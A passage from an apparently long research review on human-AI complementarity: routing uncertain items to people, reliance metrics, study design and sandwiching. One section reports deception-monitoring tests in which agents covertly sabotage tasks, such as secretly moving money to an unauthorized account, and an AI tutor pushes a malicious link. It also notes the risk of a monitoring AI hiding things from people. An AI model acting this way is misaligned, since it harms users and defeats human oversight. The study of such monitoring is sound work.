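The AI's average confidence on those 85 questions was 0.65. On questions the AI got right, it averaged 0.81 if people were also right and 0.77 if they weren't. Confidence was lowest, at 0.52, on the 211 questions that both the AI and people got wrong. Low confidence was therefore a better sign that a question was hard for everyone than that people could help with it. Even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the test answers, would have gained only 0.6 points.

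### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues then tested two forms of help on 122 questions where the AI was least confident. These were the bottom 10% from most sources and the bottom 20% from BIG-Bench.

In the first experiment, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, individual raters were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI. Their lead over the AI is less than one question in 122, so the help is better described as bringing people up to the AI's level.

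Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had got right:

| Help | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The increase on questions the AI had got wrong was not significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as over-reliance. Raters adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong, and were then right only 22% of the time. But they were no less accurate than people without help, so the suggestions did no apparent harm on average. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, the fuller displays made people much less accurate on items the AI had got wrong.

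One reason for the difference may be that misleading suggestions had few correct answers to change. Without help, people here were right on only 19% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about 61% in the fact-checking study. The second suggestion may also have helped, because it was sometimes right when the first was wrong.

The researchers read through the questions to see when suggestions worked. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing raters to one possibility in a long story. They helped least on tedious problems, where raters seemed to use them as a shortcut instead of working carefully. Raters also seemed to give too little weight to the second suggestion, even when it was right. A developer could test this by randomizing the order of the suggestions.

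Routing scored 69.3% on the full test, both with two suggested answers and without help. On the 122 questions, routing with or without help was significantly better than the AI in an analysis of individual ratings, but the gains were less than two points, and the analysis of majority votes found no significant differences.

### Splitting a question into subtasks

In the other form of help, subtask delegation, the AI divides a question into smaller ones and answers each, giving a confidence score. People answer the ones where its confidence is below 0.8, and the AI combines all the answers into a final one. The idea is that someone who can't answer a difficult question may still be able to supply a missing fact.

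The AI produced about nine subtasks per question and flagged 20% of them for people. With this delegation, final answers were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI. These results don't support the claim in Xu and colleagues' introduction that both forms of help improved people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions.

Results differed greatly between some of the sources in the average, though most of these differences are based on fewer than 20 questions. On FACTS Search, delegation raised majority accuracy from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. Answering these questions often requires linking several facts, for example to identify a politician who took a post in the same year as two other events. People could look up each fact separately.

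Delegation also raised accuracy on QuALITY from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed almost nothing to that result. The AI was confident about nearly all the subtasks and sent only 0.5% of them to people, and the final score was the same as the AI's score alone.

On GPQA Diamond, delegation got one of 12 questions right, while people without help got six. The researchers think these questions require experts to consider several constraints at once, which separate lookups can't replace. On some questions, the AI answered every subtask with high confidence, sent nothing to people and still got the final answer wrong. Part of the gap may be due to the order of the answer options. The right answer to every GPQA question was listed first, and people chose the first option unusually often, which could help them on the original questions but not on subtasks.

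The worst results were on deception. Delegation got all 17 questions wrong because the AI divided the content of the conversation into subtasks and left out the question about it. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening, and the ten subtasks were about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. No subtask in either case was to check whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

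This failure may be fairly easy to correct. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, but they haven't tested either. Any such tool would still let the AI select what people look at, which is a risk if the AI might miss the same problems as the monitored system or hide something.

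### Confidence and deception

On the deception questions, raters read a transcript and said whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The AI's confidence did not predict whether its own answers were right. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

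On the 191 low-confidence questions, the best methods reached about 0.8. On all 306 deception transcripts, 39 ways of calculating or calibrating confidence produced values close to 0.5. Calibration can't fix this because these confidence scores contain almost no information about which answers are right.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless see deception as a promising area for complementarity. Deception questions made up 19% of the test but 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right, and the ceiling on SHADE-Arena was 22 points above the AI's score. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that people noticed things that resemble everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as a wrong payment amount. If this pattern is confirmed, a router could assign questions by type of threat instead of by confidence.

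The high ceiling on deception is weaker evidence than it appears, because every question had a yes-or-no answer. People were right on 28 of the 49 deception questions the AI got wrong, but guessing would get about 24 or 25 of them right. On SHADE-Arena, people were right on 14 of the AI's 27 errors, almost exactly what guessing would produce. With ten possible answers, people would rarely correct the AI's errors by guessing. Comparing ceilings between sources with different numbers of options therefore exaggerates the potential for complementarity on deception.

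The reference labels are also questionable. In SHADE-Arena, researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a harmful secret one. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed both, and not deceptive if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed could therefore be labelled not deceptive, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. In Web of Lies, the label for dishonest assistants depended on whether the user had become less sure of a correct answer, which isn't always visible in the conversation.

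This could help explain why both people and the AI did so badly on SHADE-Arena. Of its 106 transcripts, 71 were labelled deceptive, so someone who called every one suspicious would score 67%, compared with the AI's 59%. The same problem could also partly explain why confidence scores failed, because no score can predict errors that come from the labels. Researchers would need to repeat the test with labels based on what the assistant tried to do before concluding that AI confidence is useless for detecting deception.

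### Why did the two studies come out differently?

The clearest difference is in how well people did on the items the AI was least sure about. The two groups of items made up a similar share of their tests:

| | Fact-checking study | Nine-source study |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence items | 280 of 1,918 (15%) | 122 of 952 (13%) |
| People's majority vote | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| AI's lead over people on the whole test | 7 points | 19 points |
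| Gain from routing, without help | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

In the fact-checking study, people were better than the AI on these items, so sending all of them to people improved the result. In the nine-source study, people were slightly worse, so sending all 122 questions to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points.

The kind of question probably explains much of this. A sentence from a chatbot's answer is usually about something an ordinary person can look up, and the rater has only two options. When the AI's runs split almost evenly on such a sentence, the AI is right about 60% of the time, and a careful person with a search engine can do better. A person who doesn't understand a chemistry question can help much less, however unsure the AI is.

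The results for FACTS Search, the source most similar to the fact-checking task, support this explanation. Routing gained 1.6 points on it, the same as in the fact-checking study. Of the 20 test questions from this source with the lowest AI confidence, people got nine right and the AI got six. The matching gain is partly luck, since it comes from a difference of three questions, but it suggests that routing didn't fail everywhere.

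The choice of cut-off explains less. Jain and colleagues chose theirs on the test items, which inflates the result, while Xu and colleagues chose theirs on separate items. But choosing the cut-off with hindsight would have raised the gain in the nine-source study only from 0.4 to 0.6 points.

How confidence was measured doesn't seem to be the main reason either. Jain and colleagues used agreement between repeated runs. Xu and colleagues also tried agreement, but preferred the model's stated confidence because it predicted the model's errors better.

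It is unclear from these studies whether the second would have found larger gains with better help. Its two suggested answers with explanations resemble the fuller displays that caused problems in the fact-checking study, and nobody tested showing evidence without conclusions on the nine sources. Evidence might well help people with long stories, where the AI could quote the relevant passage. It seems less likely to help with advanced science, unless the raters know enough to use it.

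Both studies also used models weaker than current ones. If a better fact-checking AI were unsure about only 5% of sentences instead of 15%, and people kept the same advantage on those, the gain from unassisted routing would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.5. Better raters would increase the gain. With the experienced raters in the later wave, unassisted routing gained 2.6 points over the same AI, compared with 1.6 points with newcomers.

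## How can reliance be measured, and lost accuracy traced to its cause?

Researchers who study AI help usually report people's accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong, and treat accepting many of its errors as over-reliance. This split is easy to compute, and it showed that the fuller displays did harm in the fact-checking study. But it can lead researchers to the wrong remedy when a human-AI team does worse than the AI alone.

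### When people seem to follow the AI both too much and too little

In the first invented example, the person alone is right on 750 of 1,000 items and the AI on 850. On the 240 items where they disagree, the AI is right 170 times and the person 70 times. The person then sees the AI's answers, keeps every answer they agree on and overrides the AI on 60 of the disagreements. Of these overrides, 25 are correct and 35 are wrong.

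The final ratings are right on 840 items. The person is 96% accurate when the AI is right and 17% accurate when it is wrong. They accepted 125 of the AI's 150 errors, which looks like severe over-reliance. But accepting every AI answer would have produced 850 correct ratings, so by that standard the person relied on it too little.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in published research. When a team is more accurate than the person alone but not the AI alone, the scores suggest that people should have followed the AI more. But researchers who split accuracy by whether the AI was right often conclude that most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting the AI's errors.

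The split also doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. In the example, the person accepted 125 of the AI's wrong answers, but had given the same answer before seeing the AI's in 80 of those cases.

### Two ratios based on changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's answer and decide again. They leave out items where the first answer and the AI's answer agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

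relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer / items where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / items where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In the example, relative AI reliance is 135/170, or 79%, and relative self-reliance is 25/70, or 36%. The person gave up most of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

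The ratios are hard to interpret without the number of items behind each. If the person kept 50% of their correct answers instead of 36%, the team would gain ten right answers. A fall in relative AI reliance from 79% to about 74% would cancel that gain, because the AI is right on many more of the disagreements. The team loses more right answers from a slight drop in the person's willingness to accept corrections when the AI is stronger.

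In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When people saw only the AI's answer, they switched to a correct AI answer 30% of the time and kept their own correct answer 72% of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, the figures were 39% and 69%.

The researchers argue that highlighting didn't simply make people follow the AI more, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence, since the data are also compatible with a fall of about ten points. The rise in AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

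The choice of reviews also affects the results. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half. This provides enough errors to estimate both ratios, but it also makes people look over-reliant if they follow the AI as often as its normal accuracy would justify.

### Following more or judging better?

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Suppose an AI gives ten yes-or-no recommendations and seven are right. A person who follows seven of the ten could score anywhere from 40% to 100% accuracy, depending on which seven they follow.

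Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. If the person picks at random which recommendations to follow, following 70% of them gives an expected accuracy of 58%, and following 90% gives 66%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

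The two ratios can help detect this problem. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to a correct AI more often than people who saw only which features had influenced it, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who got no explanation. When people switch to a correct AI more often and keep their own correct answers less often, they have probably just become more willing to follow the AI.

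Researchers don't agree on which measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, while 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance.

Even the terms for reliance conflict between studies. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while researchers who study the AI's "dominance" over people call it "beneficial over-reliance". A developer comparing studies should therefore check what the researchers counted.

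### How much accuracy was there to gain?

Guo and colleagues propose a way to separate the accuracy a team lost by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy it lost by following the AI on the wrong items. They compare the team with an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. This decision-maker doesn't know the reference label, but knows how often each answer is right for every kind of item and combination of answers.

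Suppose the 240 disagreements in the example fall into two recognizable kinds. On 80 sentences about local events, the person is right 60 times and the AI 20 times. On the other 160, the person is right 10 times and the AI 150 times. The rational decision-maker sides with the person on the local sentences and with the AI on the rest, for a total of 850 + 60 − 20 = 890 right answers.

The framework uses four scores:

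| Score | What it represents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of the person alone and the AI alone | 0.85 |
| Rational benchmark | The rational decision-maker's score | 0.89 |
| Best score at the observed reliance level | The rational decision-maker's score if they had to follow the AI as often as the real person did | 0.88 |
| Observed score | The real person's final score | 0.84 |

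The benchmark is lower than the ceiling of 0.92 because the rational decision-maker still gets wrong the 20 local sentences where the AI was right and the ten other sentences where the person was right.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which the final answer is the AI's. In the example, the person's reliance level is 180/240, or 75%, and the rational decision-maker's is 160/240, or 67%, so the person over-relies slightly. If the rational decision-maker were limited to the person's 60 overrides, it would use them all on local sentences. About 45 would be correct and 15 wrong, which gives the third score of 0.88.

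The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.04, is the attainable gain. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (0.89 − 0.88) / 0.04 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (0.88 − 0.84) / 0.04 = 1.0

The team lost a quarter of the attainable gain by following the AI too often, and an amount equal to the whole gain by overriding it on the wrong items. These losses add up to more than the attainable gain because the team finished below the baseline.

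Although this person over-relies on the AI, telling them to be more sceptical could lower their score. If they overrode 80 answers instead of 60 and chose them no better, the score would fall from 84.0% to about 83.7%. It would be more useful for a developer to tell them that their overrides help more on local sentences.

Measuring losses in accuracy also keeps researchers from worrying about differences in reliance that don't matter. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right on a group of items, following the AI on all or none of them gives the same expected score, but a measure based only on how often people follow the AI could still show a large error.

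### What three reanalyses found

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with different kinds and amounts of AI help. Lai and Tan ranked the kinds of help by how much they improved performance. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone outperformed people with any kind of help, and that even the rational benchmark scored only slightly higher than the AI. The experiment could compare kinds of help, but none could have produced much complementarity because people's answers added so little to the AI's.

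Telling people how accurate the AI was worked better than highlighting words in the review. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but discrimination loss was lower when people knew the AI's accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people recognize where the AI was the better judge. This is a little puzzling, because a single overall figure doesn't distinguish one review from another. Perhaps people used it to decide how confident they had to be before overriding the AI.

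The second reanalysis covered the law school admission questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The teams had achieved complementarity but captured only a small part of the attainable gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

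In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis showed no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognize the AI's errors. The earlier results for forced reflection were similar.

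If reliance loss is large, raters may need to know how accurate the AI is or have a better incentive to use it well. If discrimination loss is large, they probably need better evidence or practice recognizing the kinds of items the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that most changes will affect both losses. They add that discrimination loss can arise when people misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own.

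### Do people know something that the AI doesn't?

Before trying to reduce discrimination loss, a developer should check that people have something to contribute, which a comparison of overall accuracy can't settle.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a statistical test of whether an expert's judgements contain information beyond the data available to an algorithm. Researchers pair cases that look the same in those data, then randomly swap the expert's judgements within some of the pairs. If the expert knows nothing beyond the data, swapping should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If accuracy usually falls, the judgements contain additional information.

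Suppose there are 100 pairs of sentences, each with one accurate and one inaccurate sentence that an AI rater can't tell apart. A person has labeled one sentence in each pair accurate and the other inaccurate. If the person has no additional information, they should label about 50 pairs correctly. They would label at least 65 correctly by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with internal bleeding. The decisions appeared to reflect information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. The doctors may have seen or heard things that were not in the data.

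Raters of AI outputs usually have no such private source, since they see the same text as the AI and can search the same web. Because no two sentences are identical, researchers would probably have to match them on the AI's answer and confidence. A positive result would show that people add information to this AI's rating, but it may not hold for the next model, which might extract the same information from the text.

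A positive test also doesn't show that the information is worth having. To judge that, researchers can compare the best score achievable from the AI's answers and confidence alone with the best score achievable when they add the person's answers. In the example, the difference is four percentage points if the AI's confidence doesn't indicate when to reverse its answer. A difference of 0.2 points would hardly justify the human work, even with a perfect interface.

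A negative result should be interpreted with similar care, because a test with only 20 pairs could easily miss useful knowledge. The test also averages over raters, so it could miss information that only a few experts have.

### Limits of the rational benchmark

The framework requires an independent human answer for every item. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that people in real workflows often see the AI's recommendation immediately and never record their own answer. Asking people to record an answer first also risks anchoring them to it. In 20 of 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from a procedure that many workplaces don't use.

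Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured. The reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment suggests that it reduces reliance loss. If so, a study that asks for a first answer will underestimate the reliance loss in a workflow that doesn't. Researchers could instead get unaided answers from a separate group of raters. They would then know how the groups differ on average, but not whether a particular person had changed their mind.

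The benchmark also takes a lot of data to estimate. The rational decision-maker is assumed to know how often each answer is right on each kind of item, but if every item is a unique piece of text, each kind contains only one item. A calculation that treats the frequencies in the collected data as the true ones can then give the decision-maker the right answer every time. This raises the benchmark to its maximum and makes raters appear to miss opportunities that nobody could have recognized.

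Guo and colleagues use this calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar items, find the better choice for each group and use separate test data to avoid making the groups too small. Their main results for the three experiments use the upper bound, which probably exaggerates the room for improvement, but they report that their conclusions also held with the lower bound. A developer should calculate both, because a discrimination loss that is large only under the upper bound may reflect too little data rather than poor judgement.

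The framework also assumes that the final answer is always either the person's first answer or the AI's. This suits yes-or-no ratings better than scores from 1 to 7, where a rater who first chose 3 and sees that the AI chose 6 may settle on 5.

### Should complementarity be a yes-or-no property?

The framework measures how much of an attainable gain a team captured, but the standard definition of complementarity requires only that the team do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario suggests a stricter benchmark, which takes the lower of the person's and the AI's losses on each item and then averages across items. For yes-or-no ratings, a rule that chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can at best match this benchmark, so it never achieves complementarity under this definition.

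Ferrario also proves that, when the two ratings are probabilities for a yes-or-no question, no combination that lies between them can beat this benchmark under common loss functions. A combination outside that range might beat it. For example, if yes and no are equally likely to begin with and two independent sources each give "yes" a 70% chance, the combined chance is about 84%.

Ferrario argues that if this benchmark is the right one for high-stakes work, researchers should reconsider how they study complementarity. The benchmark seems more useful for measuring how much a team could still improve than as a pass mark. A developer choosing between an AI that is 85% accurate and a team that is 91% accurate should not reject the team for falling short of a 92% ceiling.

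The definition's silence about the size and cost of a gain is easier to fix. Ferrario and colleagues propose calculating

net gain = reduction in loss − λ × cost,

where the reduction is relative to the better of the person and the AI, and λ is the smallest improvement that an organization would accept for each unit of cost. In the fact-checking study, routing with evidence produced about 67 more correct ratings than the AI alone, for an estimated 95 hours of human work. This is worthwhile for a developer who requires half an additional correct rating per hour, but not for one who requires a whole one. The formula doesn't help an organization choose λ, so anyone who claims that a gain was efficient should report the value they used.

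Ferrario and colleagues also respond to the objection that nobody can observe complementarity at the moment of decision. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient or regulator can't check whether a human-AI team is right about a particular case, but can ask whether its procedure usually gives good results. Past complementarity is evidence that it does, as is information about how the organization tested the procedure, trained its staff and monitored changes to the AI.

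On this view, complementarity is not sufficient for reliability, since two poor raters can achieve it. It is also not necessary, because if an AI never made a mistake, a person who always accepted its answers would be using a reliable procedure even though nobody could improve on the AI.

This account of what a past study can tell a developer is sensible, but it leaves much of the practical problem open. Ferrario and colleagues don't specify how to weight each kind of evidence, so two auditors could disagree about the same procedure. They also acknowledge that updates to the AI can weaken the evidence from past performance. This limitation is serious for rating AI outputs, because developers may replace both the AI rater and the model it rates within months.

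Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because organizations would aim for the yes-or-no result and might neglect other aspects of reliability. Such a rule could also reward an organization for using a weaker AI, since it is easier for a team to beat.

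## How should a complementarity study be designed, scored and analysed?

A complementarity study has to score people alone, the AI alone and the two combined on the same items. Studies that leave out the AI alone can show at most that people do better with the AI than without it (augmentation), and most studies in the 2026 analysis of generative AI left it out.

### Fair baselines

The AI-alone score should come from the best setup the developer could use without people. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered exam questions with help from a chatbot were right 75.4% of the time, and the chatbot alone was right 57.2% of the time when asked directly. But the chatbot reached 65.6% when the researchers showed it five solved questions, had it reason through each new question 20 times and kept the reasoning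 that another model scored highest. With this better baseline, the gain over the AI falls from 18 points to 10.

The human-alone condition should ask raters the same question as the assisted condition. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, asked 13 physicians to report any abnormality they saw in 750 images. The AI checked for eight kinds of abnormality, and only those counted in the comparison. Physicians with AI help saw its verdict on each kind relevant to the image, while physicians without help didn't know which eight counted. AI help raised the share of abnormal findings that physicians caught from 54.2% to 88.5%, but some of this gain may have come from knowing what to look for. A third condition, with a checklist of the eight findings and no AI verdicts, would have separated the effect of knowing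 what to look for from the effect of the verdicts.

Researchers should also run the conditions at the same time, so that differences in raters' practice don't distort the comparison, as they probably did in the fact-checking study.

### Same raters or different ones

In a between-rater design, researchers randomly assign each rater to one condition. In a within-rater design, each rater works in every condition, so differences in skill between raters largely cancel out and the study can need far fewer raters. Suppose raters' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, AI help adds 3 points on average, and this benefit varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each rater judges enough items to measure their accuracy precisely, a between-rater study needs about 350 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, while a within-rater study needs about 22.

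The main problem with within-rater designs is that the first condition can affect the second. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, had six radiologists read 258 scans without AI and then, two weeks later, read the same scans with AI. The radiologists' median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, but they may have been faster partly because they had seen the scans before. The researchers defend the fixed order as a way to keep exposure to the AI from affecting the unaided readings, but acknowledge that memory could have influenced the results and that separate groups would avoid this.

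In a counterbalanced design, half the raters start with AI help and half start without it, which cancels out practice effects that are the same in both orders. But if the AI teaches raters something they remember, those who start with AI help would do better in the later unaided condition, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI help. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first session alone, which is a between-rater comparison.

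Radiology researchers often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. Many crowd workers won't come back after a month, so it is easier to give each rater different items in each condition. Researchers then rotate the items so that each appears equally often with and without help.

### Practice and feedback

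Most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. They found that the typical study had one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. They see this limited chance to learn as a reason to doubt that the meta-analysis's poor average result reflects what human-AI teams can do.

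Among conditions that showed AI explanations, human-AI teams did better when people also got feedback, measured against the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference in Hedges' g was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.94. Across all conditions, the difference was 0.34, with an interval that just includes zero. No study randomized whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. The 0.60 estimate is also based on only 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback.

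A new study should record the order of each rater's judgements and report accuracy separately for the early and late parts of the session. Of the ten papers with feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. Whether to give feedback depends on the job the study is meant to represent. Someone supervising an AI on questions that nobody can yet answer won't get feedback on those questions, but could practise beforehand on similar ones with known answers.

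### Pay, and raters who use AI themselves

Researchers commonly pay a flat or hourly rate. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour in their main experiments, and participants in Bowman and colleagues' exam study earned at least $20 an hour whether or not their answers were right. Flat pay is simple and predictable, but raters can't learn from it how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm, and it gives them little reason to spend time checking an AI's answer. Any bonus should be the same in every condition. Otherwise, researchers can't separate its effect from that of the AI help.

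Crowd workers in the human-alone condition may secretly use a chatbot. Suppose unaided raters would be right 70% of the time, but 30% of them copy a chatbot that is right 85% of the time. The measured human baseline would then be 74.5%. The higher baseline makes AI help look less useful. The copied answers also share the chatbot's mistakes, which makes people look less able to correct an AI.

Telling raters not to use AI may not be enough. Researchers can block pasting and record when a rater leaves the page, although a rater can still use a phone. They can also ask raters afterwards whether they used AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Another check is to have a small group work under supervision. A large gap in accuracy between that group and the online raters would suggest a problem. If raters will have access to chatbots in the real job, researchers could instead allow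 chatbots in the study and call the baseline "people with their usual tools".

### Reference labels that ordinary raters can't supply

When the task is too difficult for ordinary raters, researchers often ask a panel of experts to supply the labels. Medical researchers commonly keep these experts separate from the people being tested, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* explains. In the fetal ultrasound study, three experts judged whether each image showed an abnormality, and their majority verdict became the label. They saw only the image, not the eventual diagnosis, so the labels record what experts can see in an image, which may differ from whether the fetus had the condition.

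If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. An AI that is right 99% of the time would score about 96% against that majority, because the panel would mark some of its correct answers wrong. A weaker AI that had learned to reproduce the experts' mistakes could score higher.

Researchers sometimes correct labels after seeing the results. This is reasonable if they review a random sample, or all items on which any condition disagreed with the label. But if they review only the items on which the AI disagreed with the label, corrections can only raise the AI's score. The reviewers also shouldn't know whether an answer came from a person, the AI or a team.

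Some questions get a reliable answer later, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program crashes. A large prostate cancer study described below used tissue samples or at least three years of follow-up. This avoids making expert opinion the standard, but how a case is followed up may depend on the original judgement. Men with suspicious scans had a biopsy, while some with clear scans were only followed up, so a slow-growing cancer in the second group could have gone unnoticed. Similarly, a developer who investigates only the AI outputs that raters flag will never find out about many of the problems they missed.

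Researchers can also plant errors, as OpenAI did for the CriticGPT study, or choose items they already know the AI gets wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study that included ten scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Nine readers judged each scan with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. Because the errors are known in advance, researchers can count how many each reader accepts.

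Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to insert, and they may be easier to find than an AI's own mistakes. Items assumed to be clean may also contain errors that nobody planted. A rater who finds one would be scored as raising a false alarm, so researchers should have experts check a sample of the false alarms.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests amplified oversight while experts can still check the results. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without any help, written or otherwise, from the experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they score the result.

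The non-experts are in a similar position to future supervisors of very capable AI, who will have a knowledgeable but untrustworthy system and no easy way to check it. In the full version, the non-experts train or instruct the model until they are convinced it works, and the experts then assess whether they were right. If the attempt fails, the researchers change the oversight method and start again. They aim for a method that works on the first attempt and no longer needs experts.

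The 2022 experiment simplified this. Participants could only chat with the model, a chatbot made by Anthropic, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
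|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Chatbot alone, best setup | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

By the standard definition, this is complementarity on both tasks. Participants' notes help explain how it happened. On MMLU, they learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic, and asked about each possible answer separately after clearing the conversation. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

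But the experiment was small and broke several of the rules above. People answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it, while the chatbot alone answered the full set. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which supervisors of an advanced AI could not do.

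The table covers four people per task. The researchers had recruited five but excluded one from each task for doing too well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, respectively, but couldn't rule out cheating. Including them would have raised average unaided accuracy to about 63% and 57%. Excluding them makes sense if the study is about people who know less than the model, but it also removes the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Setting an accuracy limit in advance and applying it to a separate qualifying test would have been better.

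The people with the chatbot were sometimes confidently wrong. On the 84 MMLU questions where their combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues therefore don't claim that chatting with a model is a good enough way to supervise more capable models.

The 2025 paper *Confirmation bias* followed up this result with two experiments on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, but the forms of help it tested brought no overall advantage in either. The researchers note that it is hard for a person and a model together to outperform a model that is already very accurate. High accuracy is also a problem for sandwiching, because as models approach expert accuracy, researchers run out of tasks on which experts can score them.

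One solution is to weaken the raters by giving them less time, as the five-minute limit did, or by hiding part of the material. But a rater who is short of time can still follow an argument once the AI points to the right passage, while someone who doesn't understand the subject may not be able to. So a study that uses time limits could make oversight look easier than it will be.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a task without an answer key. A non-expert who has a piece of software in mind but can't fully specify it works with a model to write a requirements document. Experts then judge how well the document matches what the non-expert wanted. The study measures success by how close non-experts get to the result that expert supervision would achieve. This task is more like real work than a multiple-choice exam, but the score depends on how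 well the experts understand the non-expert's intentions.

### When experts disagree or the question is about values

If two of three experts call an answer misleading, using the majority label means counting the third expert's vote as an error. Researchers should at least keep the individual votes and report accuracy separately for unanimous and split items. Accuracy on the unanimous items is easier to interpret, but those items are probably also easier to judge. Dropping the split items could remove the cases where people most need help, or where AI and human judgements differ most.

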